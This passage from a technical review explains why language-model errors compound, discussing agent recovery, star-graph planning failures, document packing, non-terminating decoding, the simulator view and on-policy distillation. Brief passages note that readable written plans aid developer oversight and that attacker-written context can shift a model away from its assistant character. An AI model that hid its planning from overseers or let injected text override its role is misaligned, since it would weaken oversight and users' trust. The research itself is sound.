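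These data fit the recovery view only in part. If every error had a 20% chance of ending at each step, about 99% would end within 20 steps. Instead, nearly half never ended during the run. Some runs may have stopped too soon, but the pattern looks more like a mixture of errors that agents fix quickly and errors that they never fix. Permanent errors bring exponential decay back at a slower rate, as the last column shows for a case where half of all errors are permanent:

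| Step | Chance of being on track, all errors permanent | 20% chance of recovery at each step | Half permanent, 20% chance of recovery from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 60% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% | 0.7% |

Fixing only some of their errors also helped the agents very little. They completed 60% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 18% of those in which they fixed some, and 21% of those in which they fixed none.

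Some errors are harder to notice than others. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives syntax errors and errors of meaning separate recovery rates in its model of agents. The software that runs an agent's command catches a syntax error, but a valid command with the wrong meaning runs without an error message.

However, a model that notices an error may still fail to correct it. *SecondChance* (2026) restarted 12 models from saved points just after an error. Telling them that something had gone wrong, or where, barely changed how often they corrected it. Giving them a repair plan helped considerably, but even then the best model completed only 54% of the recoveries, and six completed fewer than 10%.

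Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The fatal error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something that contradicted the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover, but it shows that an error can persist for most of a run despite visible evidence against it.

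The recovery rate is not fixed. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) trained a model on 8,577 verified recoveries. On tasks outside its training environment, the share it solved within three attempts rose from 24% to 35%. But when it took over from a run that had gone wrong much earlier, it completed no tasks, and neither did the untrained version. The chance of full recovery therefore seems to fall as the consequences of an error build up, so a constant $r$ is too simple.

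### Do a few tokens carry most of the risk?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, keep the idea of fatal errors but confine most of the risk to a few key tokens, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, they propose

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{non}}$ approaches zero as the context grows. If a task needs only a limited number of key decisions, reliability then stops falling once the model has made them.

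The proposal is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Its main figure, that about 9% of tokens are key, comes from a study of which tokens become easier to predict with distant context. Those are not necessarily the tokens a model is likely to get wrong, or the ones that ruin the answer if it does. For example, dropping a "not" can ruin an answer even if the surrounding sentence was enough to predict the word.

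The 9% figure also counts against the conclusion. If key tokens remain 9% of the text, their number grows in proportion to its length, and the chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially. With $e_{\text{key}}=1\%$ and no other errors, a 500-token answer has 45 key tokens and a 64% chance of being correct. At 10,000 tokens, the chance is about 1 in 8,500. Reliability levels off only if the number of key tokens, $k$, stops growing. Arbuzov and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

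They also cite the gains from majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Voting works when the attempts go wrong in different ways. This would also happen if errors were independent and spread evenly over all tokens, so the gains do not favour the view that errors concentrate at key tokens.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tests this more directly. It cuts failed solutions to competition mathematics problems at ten evenly spaced points and has the model, Qwen3-4B, continue 16 times from each. In the examples it shows, continuations from early cuts often succeeded, but at some point in the solution the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low, as one would expect if a single decision had doomed the solution. These examples are selected failures of one small model, and they do not show how the number of such decisions grows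 with length.

### Long outputs that turn out correct

Language models now write long proofs that a computer checks step by step, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If errors were permanent and occurred at a constant rate, a model could make only about 7 per million tokens and still get through 100,000 tokens half the time. Agents also succeed after visible mistakes, as the 60% completion rate in Duan and colleagues' data shows, so not every error is fatal.

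The steady growth in the length of tasks that models can do is weaker evidence against constant decay. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that the tasks models complete half the time have doubled in length about every seven months since 2019, measured by how long people need to do them. Under $(1-e)^n$, an error rate that halved every seven months would produce the same trend. A better test is to plot one model's success rate against task length. With the success rate on a logarithmic scale, constant decay gives a straight line, while recovery can make the curve flatten. Miranda proposes a comparison of this kind but has not reported results.

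Checkers and retries make success on long tasks harder to interpret, because the model can succeed without noticing its own mistakes. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 1% chance of success and the checker rejects every invalid proof, 500 attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one valid proof. Checking each step takes far less computation. In a 500-step proof where each step fails 1% of the time, allowing three tries per step raises the chance of finishing from 0.7% to 99.95%.

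Machine-checked proofs are therefore good evidence against LeCun's conclusion that reliable systems must give up token-by-token generation, but they do not show how well a model recovers unaided. Software tests help in the same way, although they catch only the faults they cover. Essays and advice usually have no automatic checker.

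## The view that next-token training leaves out what deployment needs

Checkers and retries help a model that gets each step right fairly often, but they help much less if training never taught it the step. On this view, the problem is in what the model learns, and it exists before any errors accumulate.

### A task that true prefixes fail to teach

LeCun's formula assumes a model with a low error rate on true prefixes. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a simple task on which teacher forcing doesn't produce such a model.

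The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph. Several arms of equal length lead out from a central node, and every node has a number as its name. The model gets a shuffled list of the links, plus the start (the centre) and the goal (the end of one arm), and must write out the nodes from start to goal. Take a graph with two arms, 7→3→9→4 and 7→8→2→5, and let the goal be 5. The input is then

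2→5, 7→3, 9→4, 7→8, 3→9, 8→2; start 7, goal 5

and the answer is 7, 8, 2, 5. The easy way to solve it is to work backwards: 5 comes from 2, 2 comes from 8, and 8 comes from 7.

Teacher forcing does little to make the model learn this. When it predicts the 2, the prefix already contains the true 8. Only one link leads out of 8, so the model can look up that link and copy its other end. The same lookup gives 5 after 2. Only the 8 requires knowing where the goal is, because two links lead out of 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

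Once the model has learned the lookup, the later nodes provide no further training signal, and it must learn the whole backward search from a single token. A model that gets all but one of the backward steps right will still predict that token no better than by guessing, so partial progress doesn't reduce its error. If each of four steps had 10 candidate operations, training would have to find one combination out of 10,000 with no indication of which attempts were closer. Under simplifying assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

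They trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba (which has a different architecture) on up to 200,000 graphs of a fixed shape until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of arms, the same as random guessing. To check the mechanism, they supplied a randomly chosen first node. The models nearly always followed the arm starting at that node to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

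Log loss barely registers this failure. With two arms and five-node paths, a blind guess costs $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ nats on one token and nothing on the others, an average of 0.14 nats per token. Yet half the answers are wrong. The errors don't compound either, since everything after the first choice is a flawless walk down the chosen arm. (A checker and a few retries would rescue this particular model. With ten such blind choices in a row, each attempt would succeed about once in 1,024.)

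Two changes to the training made the task learnable. One reversed the answer, so that the model writes the goal first. Only one link leads back from each node, so the lookup solves every step, and even models without pretraining learned the task. The other, teacherless training, replaced the answer in the input with dummy tokens, so that the model must predict every node from the graph alone. In most cases the models couldn't fit even the training data this way, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new examples, and they got the nodes nearest the goal right first. Since the only change was to hide the answer during training, this is good evidence that revealing it was part of the problem.

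### Making the model look further ahead

In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the training data. In some examples, they copied a later stretch of the path and placed the copy, enclosed by two markers, just before the hard choice. The model, still trained with ordinary teacher forcing, learns to write a subgoal before it picks an arm. Users can also supply the subgoal themselves. The table shows accuracy on 5,000 new graphs for the version trained with copied stretches of random position and length.

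| Graph | Ordinary training | Inserted subgoals, answering directly | Inserted subgoals, writing one first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5-node paths | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 arms, 5-node paths | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 arms, 5-node paths | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 arms, 10-node paths | 50% | 50% | 91% |

The model needed to write down a subgoal only on long paths. On short paths, it chose correctly without writing one, so the training had changed what it could work out internally.

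Multi-token prediction instead trains the model to predict the next $k$ tokens at once from each prefix, so it must predict nodes whose predecessors it hasn't seen. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that predicting a single extra token was enough for the two-arm, five-node graph. Accuracy reached 100% with half a million training examples, while next-token training stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data. At inference, the model still generated one token at a time.

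To test whether multi-token prediction helped only by blocking the shortcut, they tried trees that branch at every node, where copying from the previous node doesn't work. Next-token training could learn on these trees, and it improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings. The shortcut therefore explains the complete failure on stars but not the whole gap between the two methods. The gap varied widely on other planning tasks. Predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 60% to 65% on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, and from 10% to 87% on the standard logic puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula.

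Other remedies have the model look ahead in its hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its predictions. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% on every star graph tested. It also reports that several methods of predicting tokens further ahead made next-token prediction worse, a serious drawback for a general language model. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), Noci, Bachmann and colleagues feed hidden states back into the model for several steps before it chooses a token, and report large gains on mazes and Sudoku.

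Some developers of large models have adopted multi-token prediction, but not necessarily for planning. According to *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 uses a short lookahead window of three to make generation more efficient.

### How far the result generalises

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same thing happens with stories. Suppose that novels present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. A writer has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict. But a model that is given the true conflict and backstory during training can learn to predict the resolution without learning to plan. When it writes its own stories, it might then generate conflicts at random and force resolutions onto them. Bachmann and Nagarajan don't test this conjecture, and they acknowledge that a test would be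 hard to design.

The main objection is that the star task is a special case. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) showed that part of the difficulty comes from how the task represents the graph. A follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), found several small changes that each let ordinary models learn the task with teacher forcing. These include training on arms of different lengths, sometimes setting the goal partway along the arm, and masking some answer tokens or replacing them with random ones.

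Some of these changes leave the shortcut available, so blocking it isn't necessary. Frydenlund argues that they all work by giving the model easier versions of the same search. For example, learning to reach a goal two steps away teaches the model part of what it needs to reach one five steps away. Planning may not be the hard part. In one experiment, models had to write down the first and last node of every arm before answering. They found the nodes but mostly failed to pair them up, although pairing involves no choice, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task.

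Frydenlund concludes that the failure is unlikely to carry over to complex tasks, or will be much weaker there, because such tasks contain many easier subproblems. This seems right about the complete failure, but each fix stopped working as the graphs grew, even though the largest had only five arms or 15 nodes per arm.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the revealed answer by training models to give only the first node of the correct arm. Each model trained on arms of a single length, so it couldn't build up from easier cases. A tiny transformer learned to look ahead by up to three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with extra training on the task, reached five. GPT-5.4, which was given only worked examples in its prompt and had its reasoning switched off, reached seven. These figures are generous because a model passed if it did detectably better than chance for at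 least one number of arms.

Models still failed beyond a few steps when they had no answer tokens to copy, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. In both this experiment and the original, models have to learn several hidden steps from a single token. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones, although those trained directly on eight-step problems learned nothing. This suggests the obstacle is finding the method rather than carrying it out.

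The task became easy when the training examples included the written steps of the backward search. Models then solved graphs that required 20 steps of lookahead after only 20 training updates. Reasoning models write out their work before they answer, so they avoid much of the problem. It remains when a model must commit early without working anything out first, as in the opening line of a story. This limit also helps with control, because if models can't plan many steps ahead silently, they have to write out longer plans, which developers can read.

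Models trained on next-token prediction may still have some foresight. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey that accepts the shortcut argument, also reports evidence that models internally represent units longer than a token and plan beyond the next token.

### Documents cut in two

The prefix in the star task reveals too much, but a prefix in real training text can also lack something essential.

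Developers train on windows of equal length, but documents vary in length. The usual solution, described in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is to join all the documents end to end, with a marker after each, and cut the result every $L$ tokens. This wastes no space, but the cuts can fall in the middle of a document. In the paper's example, the windows hold 8 tokens and the documents have 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3. The cuts come after tokens 8, 16 and 24 and split the first three documents, although only the 14-token one was too long for a window.

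Cutting a document into training windows can separate a statement from the text that supports it. If a program defines a variable called "config" in one window and uses it in the next, the second window trains the model to use an undefined name. If a news article ends with a summary that mentions "Monday morning" and the cut removes the date, the model has to predict a detail it can't get from the text. Ding and colleagues argue that this teaches models to make things up and to rely less on the context, even when it is complete.

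They illustrate the harm with a sequence of zeros and ones. A fair coin decides the first digit, and each later digit independently matches the first with probability $p$. Model A trains on whole sequences. Model B trains on sequences cut in two just after the first digit. Both have unlimited data.

Let $p=0.9$ and suppose both models receive the first digit of a new sequence, a 0. Model A has learned that the first digit sets the pattern, so it gives the next digit a 90% chance of being 0. Model B was trained with only later digits in context, so it treats the 0 as another imperfect copy of a missing first digit. Two copies agree if both are correct or both are wrong, so model B gives the next digit a probability of $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$ of being 0. Its expected loss on that digit is 0.350 nats, compared with 0.325 for model A. More data won't help, because model B has learned the cut sequences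 perfectly. The gap closes as more digits appear, but more slowly when $p$ is low, because each digit then gives little information about the missing one.

The remedy is to cut only documents that are longer than a window and pack everything else whole. The software sorts the pieces by length and puts each in the fullest window that still has room for it. In the example, the 14-token document becomes pieces of 8 and 6, and everything still fits in four windows: 8, 7, 6+2 and 5+3. On real data, this method needed at most 0.01% more windows.

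Ding and colleagues trained pairs of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that differed only in this step:

| Test | Joined and cut | Packed whole |
|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction that conflicts with a memorised phrase, 2,000-token windows | 35.6% | 41.6% |
| The same, 8,000-token windows | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| Programs with an undefined name (the MBPP test) | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| Sentences written when asked for three, 2,000-token windows | 4.9 | 3.1 |
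| Common sense and general knowledge, 2,000-token windows | 64.4% | 64.8% |

The first row shows a relative gain of 16.8%, and undefined names fell by 58.3%. Both changes are the largest of their kind in the study. The pattern supports the explanation, because packing helped most where the answer depends on the context and hardly at all where the model can rely on what it remembers. The results are also strong evidence that a detail of how developers prepare the data can affect behaviour in use, since the models differed in no other way.

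How much this still matters should depend partly on window length. A document of $n$ tokens that fits in a window of $L$ tokens has about an $n/L$ chance of being cut. For a 1,000-token document, that is 49% with windows of 2,048 tokens, 12% with 8,192 and 1.5% with 65,536. The test results are mixed. With the longer windows, packing helped only about half as much on the two tests of following the context, but it helped more on many of the others. Books and large programs exceed even long windows, so some cuts are unavoidable.

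### Texts that never end

A language model's output may never end, even though every document it was trained on does. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that this can happen even when the model itself assigns endless texts a probability of zero.

Suppose a model gives the end token a probability of 5% at every step, but ten other tokens are always more likely. If the software samples from the full distribution, the text ends after 20 tokens on average. If it samples from only the ten most likely tokens, the text never ends, because the end token is always discarded. The text also never ends if the software always picks the most likely token. This problem can't show up in training, because the log loss is calculated from the model's full distribution and the software truncates it only when generating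 text.

When a small GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia always chose the most likely token, 38% of its continuations hadn't ended after 500 tokens. One solution is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. Welleck and colleagues also built a model in which the probability of ending can only rise as the text goes on. All its continuations ended within 500 tokens, but its perplexity on real text was worse, at 27.3 compared with 20.9 for the ordinary model.

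Choi, Cho and Lee (2022) explained why in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*. The text may well end after "I am a boy", but if it continues with "and you are a girl", the probability of ending has to drop in the middle of the new clause. That can't happen if the probability can only rise. Their version lets the probability move freely above a floor of $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$ at step $t$, which slowly rises to 1.

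This kept perplexity at 20.7, the same as for the unmodified model. But the best setting, $\epsilon=0.00001$, puts the floor at only 1% after 1,000 tokens, and the floor doesn't pass 50% until about 69,000. The share of texts still running at 1,000 tokens therefore fell only from 0.27 to 0.23. A higher floor reduced the share to 0.07 but raised perplexity to 21.6. Sampling from only the two most likely tokens reduced the share to zero without changing the model, so for GPT-2 the problem came mostly from always choosing the most likely token.

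### Which document is this?

A window that starts in the middle of an article does not include the title, so the model has to infer from the remaining text what kind of document it is. On the simulator view, a base model makes this kind of inference all the time, and its behaviour depends on what it infers.

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argues that a model trained to predict text resembles a law of physics more than a person. Just as the same law governs rocks and animals, the same model can continue a physics lecture or a villain's monologue. The essay calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. A character may have goals, but they are not the model's goals, and the character disappears when the scene changes.

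*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a language model's character to the object in a game of 20 questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start, but a language model can play without picking one, as long as each answer is consistent with the earlier ones. Many objects remain possible at each point, and each answer rules some out. Similarly, the text so far is compatible with a range of characters. The comparison describes behaviour and does not imply that the network stores a list of characters.

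Probability theory makes this precise. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, consider a model whose training text comes from several sources $f$, such as Wikipedia and Reddit, without labels. Its prediction is then a weighted average:

$$p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})=\sum_f p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},f)\;p(f\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The first factor is what source $f$ would write next. The second, the belief, is the probability that the text so far comes from $f$.

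Suppose that one training document in ten is a forum thread and the rest are encyclopedia articles. The odds of a forum are then 1 to 9 before any text appears. The prompt consists of three sentences, each three times likelier on a forum than in an encyclopedia, given the ones before. Each sentence multiplies the odds by 3:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 3\times 3\times 3=\frac{27}{9}=3$$

Odds of 3 to 1 in favor of a forum are a probability of 75%. If "lol" makes up 1% of the next words on a forum and 0.01% in an encyclopedia, its predicted probability has risen from 0.11% to 0.75%, though nobody asked for a change of style. According to Castillo and colleagues, whoever writes the context controls the model's belief about what kind of text it is reading, so a few sentences from a user, a web page or an attacker can change that belief.

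When a language model generates freely, some of the text it conditions on is its own. Suppose that 60% of forum sentences are chatty, compared with 20% of encyclopedia sentences, and that an ideal predictor initially assigns a 10% probability to the text being a forum thread. It writes a chatty sentence with probability $0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.2=24\%$. A chatty sentence raises the probability of a forum thread to 25%, and a formal one lowers it to 5.3%. The average is still 10%, so plain random sampling does not drift towards either source on average. But each text gradually settles on one of them, and about one in ten becomes a forum thread. This correctly reproduces the proportions in the training data, but it doesn't help a user who wants an encyclopedia article every time.

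Other ways of choosing tokens upset this balance, such as always picking the likelier kind of sentence. A model that starts with a 10% belief that the text is from a forum then writes only formal sentences, and after three of them the belief has fallen to 1.4%. If the user has already written four chatty sentences, the belief starts at 90%, so the model writes only chatty ones and the text becomes more and more like a forum. In both cases the model's own output turns a moderate belief into near certainty.

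The simulator view also suggests a different reason why mistakes might lead to more mistakes. In the imitation-learning argument, an error takes the model into unfamiliar contexts, where it predicts badly. In the simulator view, this can happen even in familiar contexts. The training data contains plenty of careless writing, so a blunder is evidence of a careless author, and a good predictor will expect more blunders. *Simulators* says of predictors that "being smarter does not make you unable to predict stupid systems", and a better model would infer the author's carelessness more sharply.

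The weighted average alone doesn't show that real models behave this way. The equation always holds for a perfect predictor, however the text is divided into sources, but an actual network may update its predictions too much or too little. Castillo and colleagues present it as a simplified model and use it to motivate a separate channel that tells the model what kind of text to write. An account based only on what the text says also omits that post-trained models react differently to text they wrote themselves.

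Still, it is useful to think of post-training as a large change in the formula's starting odds. If post-training made the assistant character 10,000 times more likely than a rude forum user, nine sentences that each favoured the forum user by 3 to 1 would reverse the odds. For each further factor of 10,000, reversing them would take only eight or nine more sentences. On this simple account, enough contrary text can overcome any fixed starting advantage, so a developer who wants the character to last must also train the model to give such text less weight.

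## The view that training on a model's own output closes the gap

On this view, if a model makes errors because it was never trained to continue its own text, developers should have it generate text during training and learn from corrections or scores on that text, so that it continues the same kind of prefix in training as in use.

### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues designed the algorithm DAgger to escape the quadratic bound. In DAgger, an expert labels the situations that the learner itself gets into. The first learner trains on a recording of the expert, and in each later round a new learner trains on all the examples so far, including those from earlier learners' mistakes. The developer then keeps the learner that did best in validation.

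Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate in the situations it gets into itself, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong decision can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Over $T$ steps, the learner's expected cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, $T=100$ and $u=3$, that is 0.3, whereas the quadratic bound allows 10.

This result depends on several conditions. The expert must be able to recover from mistakes; otherwise $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. Some available learner must do well on the situations from all the rounds combined. The training method must be "no-regret", meaning its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single learner in hindsight. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $uT$.

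Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game. A learner that trained only on a person's driving kept falling off the track, and more laps of data didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show it how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a learner trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the only output of its own that the learner used was its guess for the previous letter. Teacher forcing got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger got 85.5%.

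### Rewards and teachers for text

Training language models on their own output was hard because no expert could compute the best next word after an arbitrary string. Reinforcement learning needs no such expert because it scores the finished text. On-policy distillation uses a stronger language model as the expert because it can give next-token probabilities after any prefix.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, known as REINFORCE, the model writes a text $y$, receives the reward $r(y)$, and changes its parameters in the direction

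$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\,\big]$$

In practice, the software usually subtracts the average reward for several attempts at the same problem from each attempt's reward. Training then makes each token in an above-average attempt more likely and each token in a below-average attempt less likely. The model wrote all the prefixes itself, and an attempt in which it makes a mistake and corrects it earns the full reward, so the model can learn to recover from mistakes.

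The drawback is that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, whether the attempt has 100 tokens or 10,000. When the answer is wrong, training lowers the probability of the sound steps along with the faulty one. If the model never succeeds, it gets no useful signal.

On-policy distillation provides feedback on every token. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, trained a small student model to minimise

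$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\big)\right]$$

where the student writes $y$ in answer to a prompt and $D$ measures how far apart the two next-token distributions are. As in DAgger, each update treats the student's texts as given and ignores the fact that changing the student would change them.

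The choice of $D$ matters when the student is too small to match the teacher. The usual choice, forward KL divergence, penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, so the student spreads its probability widely and sometimes generates text the teacher would not. Reverse KL penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, which tends to produce better but less varied text. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the task.

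The student models had 77 to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. Averaged over the student sizes, training on the students' own outputs improved summarisation 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did, translation 1.7 times as much and arithmetic 1.9 times as much. All the students had already had supervised training, because a teacher's feedback on incoherent text is of little use.

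Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a version for current models that uses reverse KL. One training step goes as follows:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts (by default, four answers to each of 64 prompts), and the software stores the probability the student gave to each token.
2. The teacher processes each answer in a single pass, which yields its probabilities for the same tokens. The teacher doesn't write anything.
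3. The software gives each token the reward $\log p_{\text{teacher}}-\log p_{\text{student}}$.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gave it 0.02, the reward is $\ln(0.02/0.4)\approx-3.0$. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the reward is about +1.1. Each reward applies only to its own token and doesn't reflect what that token leads to.

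The largest reported gains come from the team behind the Qwen3 models, whose results Thinking Machines Lab cites. After ordinary distillation, a student solved 55.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised this score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own replication, Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise an 8-billion-parameter student's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It estimated that ordinary distillation would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times the compute, depending on whether generating the teacher's answers is included. That estimate extrapolates a trend, so it's less certain than the other figures.

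Training a model on its own text isn't enough to close the gap. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, without a teacher to score them, the model got worse at following instructions. This is probably because any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's overall distribution, so each update changes the model a little. After a while, the stored answers are no longer the ones it would give.

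A fixed teacher prevents this and can undo earlier damage. Training on company documents lowered Qwen3-8B's score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%, even though 30% of the training data was ordinary chat. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher then raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

### Is the teacher reliable on the student's text?

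One of Thinking Machines Lab's examples also shows a weakness of the method. The question is how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, and the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as pure arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it. So once a student has made a mistake, a teacher that only predicts the next token may not penalise the errors that follow from it.

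Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, argue that the teacher also has an exposure bias, which they call reversed exposure bias. Its training rarely included flawed reasoning like the student's, so its guidance on such text is poor. They found that teachers gave the student's tokens consistently lower probabilities than the student did, and that a teacher's predictions after student-written and teacher-written text grew further apart as the texts got longer.

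Both measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. The gap between the two log probabilities, averaged over text that the student samples, is the reverse KL divergence. This is positive whenever the teacher differs from the student, so the first result would hold for any such teacher. The second result is weak because even a perfect teacher should predict different next tokens for two texts that have gone in different directions.

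Their remedy is to stop the student when the teacher finds a step too unlikely, go back to the point where the trouble began, and have the teacher continue from there. The training text then contains the student's mistake, a word such as "However", and the teacher's correction. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, this raised a student's average score to 66.6%, compared with 52.8% for supervised training on the teacher's answers. But in a comparison with a smaller teacher and student, plain on-policy distillation did about as well:

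| Training method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the teacher's answers | 18.8% | 21.3% | 69.0% |
| On-policy distillation | 32.9% | 30.4% | 79.2% |
| Backtracking | 33.8% | 31.7% | 79.0% |

(AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and the students tried each one eight times, so the last two methods differ by two correct attempts out of 240.) Any reversed exposure bias was therefore too small here to cancel the benefit of practising on the student's own text, though backtracking takes less compute.

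### Fresh text, stored text and the teacher's text

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* whether the student's text needs to be fresh. In their variant, the student writes one answer to each prompt before training begins, the teacher scores these answers once, and the student trains on that fixed set. Everything else stays the same. The stored answers gave better results than fresh ones in 14 of 17 student-teacher pairs, with models of 1.5 to 235 billion parameters, and cut training time by a factor of up to 11.4.

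Stored answers had a larger advantage when the two models were less similar at the start. The researchers measured similarity by comparing each model's 64 most likely tokens at every position of the student's answers and calculating the share that appeared on both lists. The correlation between this overlap and the advantage of stored answers was -0.73. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student and an overlap of 62.5%, average accuracy on four recent competitions rose from 9.0% to 26.2% with fresh answers and to 39.8% with stored ones. In a pair with an overlap of 89.3%, both methods raised the student's accuracy from 67.1% to 74.1%.

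That 13.6-point gap is the largest in the study, and it is partly due to length. The fresh answers in that comparison could run to 16,000 tokens. When both kinds were limited to 4,000, the gap at the end of training was 9.5 points. Length is also part of Zhao and colleagues' explanation. Training on fresh answers tends to make them longer and full of repeated self-correction, and the later parts look less and less like anything the teacher would write. As this explanation predicts, raising the length limit hurt a pair with low overlap and helped one with higher overlap.

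Stored answers work only if they are reasonably good. When the student was a base model, its first answers were too weak, and fresh ones did better. Replacing the student's stored answers with the teacher's also lowered accuracy, so the student's own mistakes did seem to matter, even if they were slightly out of date. (One pass through the prompts took only about 110 updates, which limits how out of date they could become.)

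*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the method succeeds only if student and teacher have compatible ways of reasoning and the teacher has abilities that the student's training didn't already provide. A teacher can score higher on tests without meeting these conditions.

A more basic objection is that earlier comparisons didn't test ordinary distillation fairly. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) studies the common case in which developers train several specialists from one model and then combine their skills in a single student. According to its survey of recent releases, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 combine the skills on-policy, while MAI-Thinking-1 uses supervised training on the specialists' answers.

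They tuned each method separately on four models. For Qwen3-8B, every method recovered 97–99% of the specialists' gains, but on-policy training took 15 to 23 times as much GPU time as supervised training (not counting the one-off generation of the specialists' answers). They also repeated four published comparisons, tuning the learning rate separately for each method and training the supervised one only on the teacher's successful answers. The advantage of on-policy distillation shrank from 5.5 points to 0.5, from 6.6 to 2.8, from 34.3 to 2.8, and from 6.0 to 0.1.

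Shared origins probably explain much of this. A specialist that started as a copy of the student still writes much as the student does, so its answers contain prefixes the student could plausibly have written, and there is little mismatch to remove. Xie and colleagues therefore also tried larger teachers with a 1.7-billion-parameter student. On a set of three agent tasks, the results were:

| | Teachers of the student's size | Teachers with 8 billion parameters |
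|---|---|---|
| Share of teachers' gains recovered, supervised | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Share of teachers' gains recovered, on-policy | 96.8% | 73.3% |
| Change on other tasks, supervised | -5.4 points | -14.8 points |
| Change on other tasks, on-policy | -2.1 points | -3.3 points |

With distant teachers, supervised training taught the target skills better but damaged the student's other skills far more. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether the test covers only the skills the teachers taught.

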